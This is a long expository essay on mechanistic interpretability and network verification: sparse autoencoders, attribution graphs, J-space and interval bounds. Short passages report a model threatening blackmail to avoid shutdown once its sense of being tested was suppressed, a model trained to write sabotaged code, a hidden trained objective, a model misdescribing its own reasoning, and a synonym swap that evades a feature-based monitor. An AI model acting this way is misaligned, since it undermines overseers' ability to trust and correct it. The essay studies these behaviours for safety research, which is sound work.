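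Suppose the gender reading is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the number reading is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the two readings (apart from a scale factor). Now swap only the sum, from a sentence about a woman into one about a man:

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
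| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| First sentence after the swap | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The number reading is now plural, so the model writes "are". The rotation created this apparent link between gender and the choice of verb. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search, with linear maps, finds spurious variables of this kind in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

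### New inputs and checks on each step

A better test is to try the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. They say their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting, because it guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

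This reply matters most for safety, because a developer wants a description to predict what happens on untried inputs. It also means the evidence depends on which inputs the researcher held back. Testing on new names shows whether a map has memorised names, but not whether it would still hold in Filan's example of a system that changes its behaviour when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

Another weakness is that interchange accuracy compares only final outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a faithful explanation must also match what the network computes at each layer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn a similar demand into four axioms. They use one function to translate activations into the explanation's symbols and another to translate symbols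 back into activations, then make four comparisons:

| | One step of the explanation | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the internal values | Does the step give the right symbols, starting from the network's own state? | Are the symbols still right, starting from the input? |
| Put the explanation's values into the network | Does the output stay the same? | Does the output stay the same? |

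Each answer must be yes with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution. The right-hand column is necessary because errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong 2% of the time, the whole explanation could be wrong up to 40% of the time. With 50 steps that limit reaches 100%, so checking single steps guarantees nothing about the whole. Logic designers avoid this problem because each gate restores its signal.

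Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. According to their analysis, the first part of the network sorts the formula into clauses, and the second part tries possible assignments of the variables. They could check each axiom with little compute by counting violations on test inputs, but this method has the same limits as other tests on random inputs.

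### Different networks, one algorithm

Some of the apparent disagreement between explanations disappears at a higher level of description. Researchers had concluded that networks learn different methods for *modular addition*, the clock-style addition mentioned earlier, which has been studied more thoroughly than almost any other task. The two best-known methods both place the numbers around a circle, and one network can contain both. The "clock" method adds the angles of the two inputs, while the "pizza" method averages the two points.

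McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number must be 10.

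The networks do this less sharply. Each neuron responds to a wave of some frequency around the circle and is active for a set of answers that includes the right one. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets, so when the network adds up their contributions, only the right answer gets strong support from every frequency.

If each frequency rules out a share of the wrong answers, as this description says, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of n, the number at which the addition wraps around. This prediction can be tested. McCracken and colleagues proved that for n = 59, four random frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by a tenth of its own score. For n = 3,481, which is 59 squared, seven are enough. They trained clock, pizza and plain networks with many values of n, and the number of frequencies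 closely followed a logarithmic curve in all three types.

On this account, clock and pizza are details below the abstraction layer, like the choice of adder in a processor. But a description can also seem universal because it is too loose to rule anything out, as in the theorem about unrestricted maps. The prediction about frequencies is good evidence that this description is not too loose.

The result covers small networks trained only on this task. A language model may solve a similar problem differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

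### Treating a chip like a brain

All of these tests begin with an algorithm that somebody has already thought of. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much researchers could learn without one by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip whose layers engineers fully understand.

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed its silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this wiring can run old games and show the state of every transistor at every moment, far more than neuroscientists can record from a brain. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They hoped to recover the layers that students of electrical engineering learn, from transistors up to instructions.

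They first removed transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to general parts such as adders, which one game needed and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

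The other methods had similar problems:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type, though some groups matched real functions, such as controlling registers |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the screen | Some transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
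| Correlate transistors | Pairs almost independent, large groups strongly coordinated | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Infer which regions influence which | Some correct links | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
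| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Signals that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

Several results looked much like published findings about brains. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal interesting structure but not the hierarchy that explains how the chip works, and that more data would not solve this.

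They also acknowledge that they recorded only the start of three complicated programs, and that damaging single transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated one simple operation. They add that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. An interchange intervention could test such a guess, but the researcher would first have to think of binary numbers and registers. A researcher who suspected that eight wires hold a register could copy their values from one run into another and check whether the chip adds the new number.

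### Sealed levels and wholes

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects that the chip is a misleading stand-in for a brain. Engineers design each level of a computer so that people working on the other levels can ignore it. The chip's designers didn't arrange its transistors with Donkey Kong in mind, so there is little reason for any transistor to correspond to something in the game. Brains and neural networks, by contrast, change gradually and as a whole. Training adjusts weights throughout a network in response to errors in its final output, which ties the network's parts more closely to the things it deals with.

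The essay cites evidence that probing from outside works better in such systems. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and have erased particular memories in animals. Interpretability researchers have found many understandable features in language models and used them to steer the output. Another difference supporting the objection is that the game's rules were in a program outside the chip, whereas a network's weights hold both its general machinery and what it has learned about the world.

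I find no conflict between the two observations.

Jonas and Kording's methods missed the excellent digital layer in the chip they studied, so failing to find a layer inside a network is weak evidence that none exists. Their Donkey Kong transistors also show that a part can seem to have a meaning it lacks.

If the essay is right, researchers should expect to find more inside a network than inside a chip, but the same argument gives them less reason to rely on what they find. The 6502's designers isolated its levels from one another, which makes the levels safe to build on and is partly why they are hard to see from outside. Training doesn't impose this isolation, so a later layer can use any detail of an earlier one that lowers the loss, including details that a researcher's description leaves out. The description may therefore fail to predict what the network does, even when the feature it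 describes is easy to find and steer.

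## How far features and circuits describe a real network

To find candidates for an interchange intervention without guessing, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from the network's activations. If the dictionary were good enough, its entries could serve as an abstraction layer for the network, as 0s and 1s do for a chip.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

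An activation x is a list of d numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list f, with one number for each dictionary entry, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one entry, scaled to length 1. Over billions of activations, training adjusts the W's and b's to reduce

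loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Afterwards a person or a language model reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and names it, for example "Golden Gate Bridge".

The penalty also shrinks entries below their correct values. Suppose x lies exactly 1 unit along one entry's direction. The loss is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives f = 0.9 instead of 1. Many later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

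To serve as an abstraction layer, such a dictionary would have to capture nearly everything the network uses. Its entries should stay the same when the random seed or the dictionary's size changes, because the layer's contract needs fixed terms. Knowing only which entries are active should also be enough to predict what the network does next.

### What the dictionary leaves out

In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in those activations, with fewer than 300 entries active per token on average. If 35% of the variance is missing, the error is typically 59% (√0.35) as large as the activation's distance from the average activation. The same year, OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. When its researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt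 from the dictionary, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Wes Gurnee tested how much these reconstruction errors matter in GPT-2 small by replacing activations either with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The errors therefore lie disproportionately in directions that the later layers use. Networks often tolerate small random changes to their activations, but a developer can't assume that they will tolerate these errors too.

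Bigger dictionaries have smaller errors, but they may not fix this. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the activation, so a large part of what the dictionary misses has structure. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

### Different dictionaries, different entries

One San Francisco entry in Anthropic's dictionary of 1 million entries split into two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the largest one. This *feature splitting* is fairly harmless when the new entries divide up the old one neatly, but sometimes they leave gaps in its coverage.

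The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "means short" along two perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 for the word "short". Using one entry for each direction would give a total activity of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions can represent exactly the same activation with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn an entry for "short" and leave the "starts with S" entry off for that word. David Chanin and colleagues found cases like this in real dictionaries in 2024 and named them *feature absorption*. Someone reading the "starts with S" entry would see a detector that works on most words and fails on a few for no visible reason.

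In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives the right units. Such units would have to form a complete set, and none could be divisible into smaller ones. They first added entries from large dictionaries to small ones. Some of these improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionaries had been incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary, and it broke many entries into parts. The entry for "Einstein", for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They therefore advised choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

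That is not necessarily a problem, since descriptions at different levels of detail can suit different purposes. But they should still agree about the main structure of the network. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the entries were shared.

A sensible name for an entry is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and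 argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives.

*Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, deal with some of these problems. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, each made of the first m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on of the same entries. Each of these has to rebuild the activation by itself, and the loss adds up all their errors:

loss = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + … + |x − x̂ₙ|²

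The smallest dictionary has no room for a "short" entry, so it must keep "starts with S" intact. In tests by Bart Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, this greatly reduced absorption, although the full dictionary rebuilt activations slightly less accurately. Google DeepMind used the method for a large set of dictionaries it released publicly that December. The method makes the units more orderly, but someone still has to choose the dictionary sizes.

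### A test on harmful prompts

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah reported how well dictionaries did at a practical task, detecting from a model's activations whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. The baseline was a linear probe trained on the raw activations.

| Detector | Prompts like the training data | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
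| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One dictionary entry | Poor | Poor |
| About 20 dictionary entries | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

The last row shows that the dictionary had discarded information about harmful intent. The gap appeared on unfamiliar prompts, where people had hoped that human-readable units would do better than an opaque classifier. Another group compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for dictionaries. DeepMind's team moved most of its effort to other methods.

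Defenders of dictionaries reply that this was the wrong test, because a dictionary can suggest concepts nobody has thought of, while a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone already has in mind. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, auditors used a dictionary to help uncover an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. This is a good reason to use dictionaries for exploring, but it doesn't justify concluding that a model is safe because no worrying entry was active. The relevant entry might be missing from the dictionary, or it might fail to activate in some cases where it should.

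### Tracing a calculation with attribution graphs

A dictionary lists the features present in an activation, but not how the network computed them or what it does with them next. Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, published in March 2025, connect these features into circuits.

Building an attribution graph starts with a *replacement model*, in which *transcoders* take the place of the original model's neurons. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict a neuron block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. In the ones Anthropic's researchers trained, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

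To study one prompt exactly, they add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between what the real neurons wrote and what the transcoders predicted. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines where each token takes information from. Apart from the entries' own on-off thresholds, everything is now linear, so the contribution of one entry to another is a simple product:

contribution = (activity of the first entry) × (strength of its connection to the second)

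The researchers remove the weak connections and group similar entries, and what remains is the graph.

Adding the error nodes makes the replacement reproduce the original model's output on that prompt by construction, so the exact match is not evidence that the entries explain the output. The graph doesn't explain the error nodes, so when much of the output comes from them, much of it remains unexplained.

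One graph shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers and activate others that represent a sum somewhere near 92. At the same time, a separate set of features detects that a number ending in 6 is being added to a number ending in 9, so the sum must end in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 fits both. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in different kinds of text, for example when the model works out the year of a journal article from its volume number.

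When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It actually used a different algorithm, and a reader who trusted the description could not discover the error from Claude's correct answers.

The researchers checked their graphs by changing entries in the original model. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", a graph showed entries for Texas leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with entries for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tests causation, but only for the parts that the graph includes. Anthropic wrote that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to understand. The first version of the graphs also didn't explain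 why attention went where it did, which Anthropic began to address in July 2025.

Each graph covers one prompt, so it is more like one worked addition problem than a description of the adder. Researchers have to compare many graphs to find the general rule, and the same circuit may not handle the next prompt.

### J-space

A method from July 2026 takes its units from the model's own vocabulary instead of learning a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a question about cause and effect. If someone nudges the residual stream at some layer, which words does the model become more likely to say, now or later in the text? For each layer ℓ, they compute

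J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's ordinary output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The method is called the *Jacobian lens*, and it gives each token its own direction at each layer. *J-space* is the set of activations that a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, can add up to.

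The first experiments in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the direction for one concept with the direction for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" partway through the network, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. A single swap from "France" to "China" correctly changed the answers to separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several later computations used the same representation.

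Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they used each part to try to swap in a different item. With both parts scaled to the same strength, the inside part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, and the outside part did so 5% of the time.

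What J-space does not control is just as informative. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space:

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Franc instead of peseta |
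| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish, as before |

J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers deleted its most active contents throughout the text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The J-space has some clear advantages over a learned dictionary as an abstraction layer. The vocabulary fixes its units, so they don't change with the random seed, and they predict the effects of swaps that nobody used to find them. There is also a hint of restoration. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an added experiment with ambiguous evidence. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but later the J-space switched quickly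 to one interpretation, rather like a gate that receives a voltage in the forbidden zone and settles on a 0 or a 1. The same volume contains Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

The lens works only over a narrow range, though. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and near the end they turn into a prediction of the next word. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. A property can also affect behaviour without appearing in the lens, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue a sentence that needed an adjective, it produced one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It appeared only when they asked the model to name the part of speech.

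So a worrying word in J-space is useful evidence, and much stronger evidence than its absence. For example, in one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. When Anthropic suppressed the directions associated with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its clean record had partly depended on representing the scenario as a test, and that representation would be absent in real use.

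### Cammarata on readable neurons

All of these methods add something to the network to read it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had earlier helped popularise superposition, proposes that a network's own neurons are its natural parts and that researchers had misread the famous evidence against them.

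That evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. After this change, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, those neurons should have combined unrelated things.

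For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction, or *pole*, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

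The essay is explicitly a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns that its percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports firmer numbers for a Qwen *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given only an AI agent's description of a neuron, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using descriptions in place of a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

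Both results are impressive, but random text is an easy comparison because most passages have nothing to do with a given neuron. A related passage that doesn't activate the neuron would be harder to reject. The remaining 27% would also matter more if someone replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once, unless the errors cancelled out.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found support for part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model contributed the name "John" in two contexts that seem unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Part 2*, they used neurons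 to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers, much like the dictionary entries in DeepMind's test.

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly object to the conclusions people drew from it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several replies that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would make the public too optimistic. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also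 thought it stretched the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could label nearly every transistor in the 6502 "part of the adder" or "part of a register" and still not know what Donkey Kong does. Cammarata agrees that the result is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

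The combinations are harder to explain because so many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested looks less sparse, at 12% to 18% rather than 7.8%, once the count includes a group of neurons that is always on. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 neurons remained unexplained, each token would still depend on more than 8,000 unexplained neurons.

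It is also unclear how far the result extends. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the work but notes that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether it applies to commercial models with secret designs. According to the post, one original purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data. A neuron's description comes from ordinary text that activates the neuron, so the description is least reliable in those situations.

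### Can a leaky description still warn of danger?

Some AI safety researchers suspect that directions and simple functions of them are the highest level of description of a large network that doesn't leak extremely badly. They also expect it to be very hard to assemble these pieces into an understanding of the whole. By their standard, a good abstraction must allow accurate predictions of everything the network does. Short labels for all the parts would not meet that standard, just as a sentence about each transistor would not explain a payroll program. A reader would also need concepts such as registers and instructions, and a trained network may have no equivalent of those.

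The opposing argument is that safety doesn't require such a complete description. Nobody can predict everything a person, an animal, a company or a market will do, but people predict all of them fairly well and can sometimes change what they do. Every description loses some accuracy, and even one made of directions and simple functions leaves out rounding errors. Losing much more accuracy can be worthwhile if the description lets us identify which new situations might be dangerous. We can often identify those situations for a person we know, but nobody can do so from a list of directions.

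The pessimists can agree about people, since by their definition people don't have a good abstraction either. The disagreement is over whether a description that is wrong about many things can still be reliable about the dangerous ones.

The autoencoder results count against both camps because they show that even directions are a leaky abstraction. The entries change with the seed, and the errors fall where the network is sensitive. The J-space results give the optimists more support. J-space omits over 90% of the variance, yet it correctly predicts the effects of many swaps. Anthropic also examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" even where the output looked unremarkable, so a very incomplete description gave a warning that the model's behaviour did not.

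But the researchers knew that this model was a saboteur, so they knew which words would matter. The comparison with people also leaves out two reasons we can safely rely on people we don't fully understand. An employer who judges an applicant's honesty can draw on experience with thousands of similar people. A bank that misjudges a cashier loses only what was in the till, because it doesn't give any one cashier the keys to the vault.

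In a fairer test, auditors would examine only the internals of a model whose flaws they don't know, and write down which untried inputs they expect to make it misbehave. Someone else would then run those inputs, along with others the auditors had called safe.

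## Proving bounds on networks and training them to have separable parts

Researchers who look inside a finished network have to work with whatever structure training produced. They can instead prove limits on what the network does, sometimes without understanding how it works, or constrain training so that the network's parts are easier to separate.

### Passing intervals through a layer

A proof about a network usually covers a set of inputs, such as every image close to a given one. The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that must contain it.

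Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.9 and 1.1, and a layer with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The sum lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and so does h₁. The difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and since ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible y is then 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, and the highest is 2.2 − 0 = 2.2.

This bound is correct but loose, because y never falls below 1.8. To reach 1.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second. The intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons receive the same input.

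Such losses multiply with depth. Suppose every layer turns a pair (a, b) into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with offsets that keep all the neurons active. Every second layer undoes the one before it, so after 20 layers the two numbers return to their original values, apart from a constant. But the intervals widen by a factor of √2 at every layer and end up 1,024 times too wide.

Verification tools can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. In the small example, h₂ is either off, which makes y equal to x₁ + x₂, or on, which makes it 2x₂. Both cases give a range of exactly 1.8 to 2.2. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about a quadrillion. The general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network.

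### A noise margin for inputs

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee without looking at the layers at all. The standard version comes from Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter in 2019. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input, run the classifier on many noisy copies, and return the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change to the input shorter than R can alter the result:

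R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. Moving the input by a distance r shifts every noisy copy by the same distance. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. The two answers then tie when r reaches R. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 1.16 when p_A is 99% and p_B is 1%, and 0.64 when they are 90% and 10%.

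R is a noise margin, much like the 0.4 V margin of a logic gate. It holds for the worst direction, so it covers changes chosen by an attacker as well as random noise. But it applies only at the input, and it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong.

The radius is also small in practice. Sampling gives only an estimate of p_A, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, that estimate can't support a radius above about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was provably right within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. Changing all 150,000 colour values in a photograph by the smallest possible step moves the photograph three times as far as that radius.

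### What verification tools can check

An annual competition compares tools that prove properties of networks. A typical problem consists of a network, an image, a limit on how much each pixel may change, and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the classification stays the same or produce an altered image that changes it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes rules under which a correct result earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

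A tool called α,β-CROWN won the neural network verification competition in 2025 and 2026. It replaces plain intervals with bounds that track linear relationships between neurons, and splits a problem into smaller cases when those bounds are still too loose. The 2026 problems ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

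The competition's organisers had to tighten the rules for 2026 because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while a computer running the network rounds. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both counted as correct. Now a counterexample must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run it on one fixed version of the software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, acknowledge that for inputs very close to a boundary, the verdict can still depend on details of how the network is run.

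Some tools make a network easier to verify by first building an abstract version of it. Suppose two neurons always lie between 0.8 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer reads them with weights 0.5 and −0.2. The tool can delete both and give the next neuron an uncertain offset instead:

0.5 × [0.8, 1] − 0.2 × [0.8, 1] = [0.2, 0.34]

The smaller network produces a range of outputs that must contain the original network's output. If the whole range is safe, so is the original's output. If part of the range is unsafe, the tool checks whether the original can actually produce an unsafe output and, if not, restores some detail to the smaller network. This is an abstraction layer with a proved contract, but the contract covers only the chosen set of inputs, and the layer's parts need not mean anything to a person.

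Verification tools sometimes have bugs. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose that these tools output a proof that an independent program can check. One part of the proof would show that the smaller network is safe, and the other would show that its safety carries over to the original. They describe the work as preliminary and leave implementation and evaluation for later.

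An analyst can also simplify the property instead of the network. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, imagine a robot that reads road signs. For a slightly altered picture, the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3, and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so a verification tool can't prove which sign the network will choose. But if every other score stays below 2, the tool can prove that the network will choose one of these two, and the robot can slow down in either case. The analyst who groups the signs decides whether confusing them is acceptable.

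### Verifying an interpretation

These tools don't yet scale to a whole language model, even one as small as GPT-2, but researchers have begun to use them on single layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for parts of a model. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen matched that meaning. After a synonym swap, the strongest features related to workplace culture instead, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

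To measure the mismatch, they combined the model's own neuron block and its transcoder into one network that outputs the difference between them. They then bounded that difference over a region containing many possible synonym replacements. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. The worst cases they found by attacking the transcoder also grew, which suggests that the trend was not just the result of a loose bound.

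Retraining an autoencoder with a penalty on the bound reduced the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the twenty strongest features provably stayed among the top twenty. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

Ladner and Althoff hope to extend this to the whole model by proving that each block's outputs always fall within the range of inputs already verified for the next block. This is the static discipline for logic gates, with sets of activations in place of voltages. They can't prove this yet. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified input set is about five times too small.

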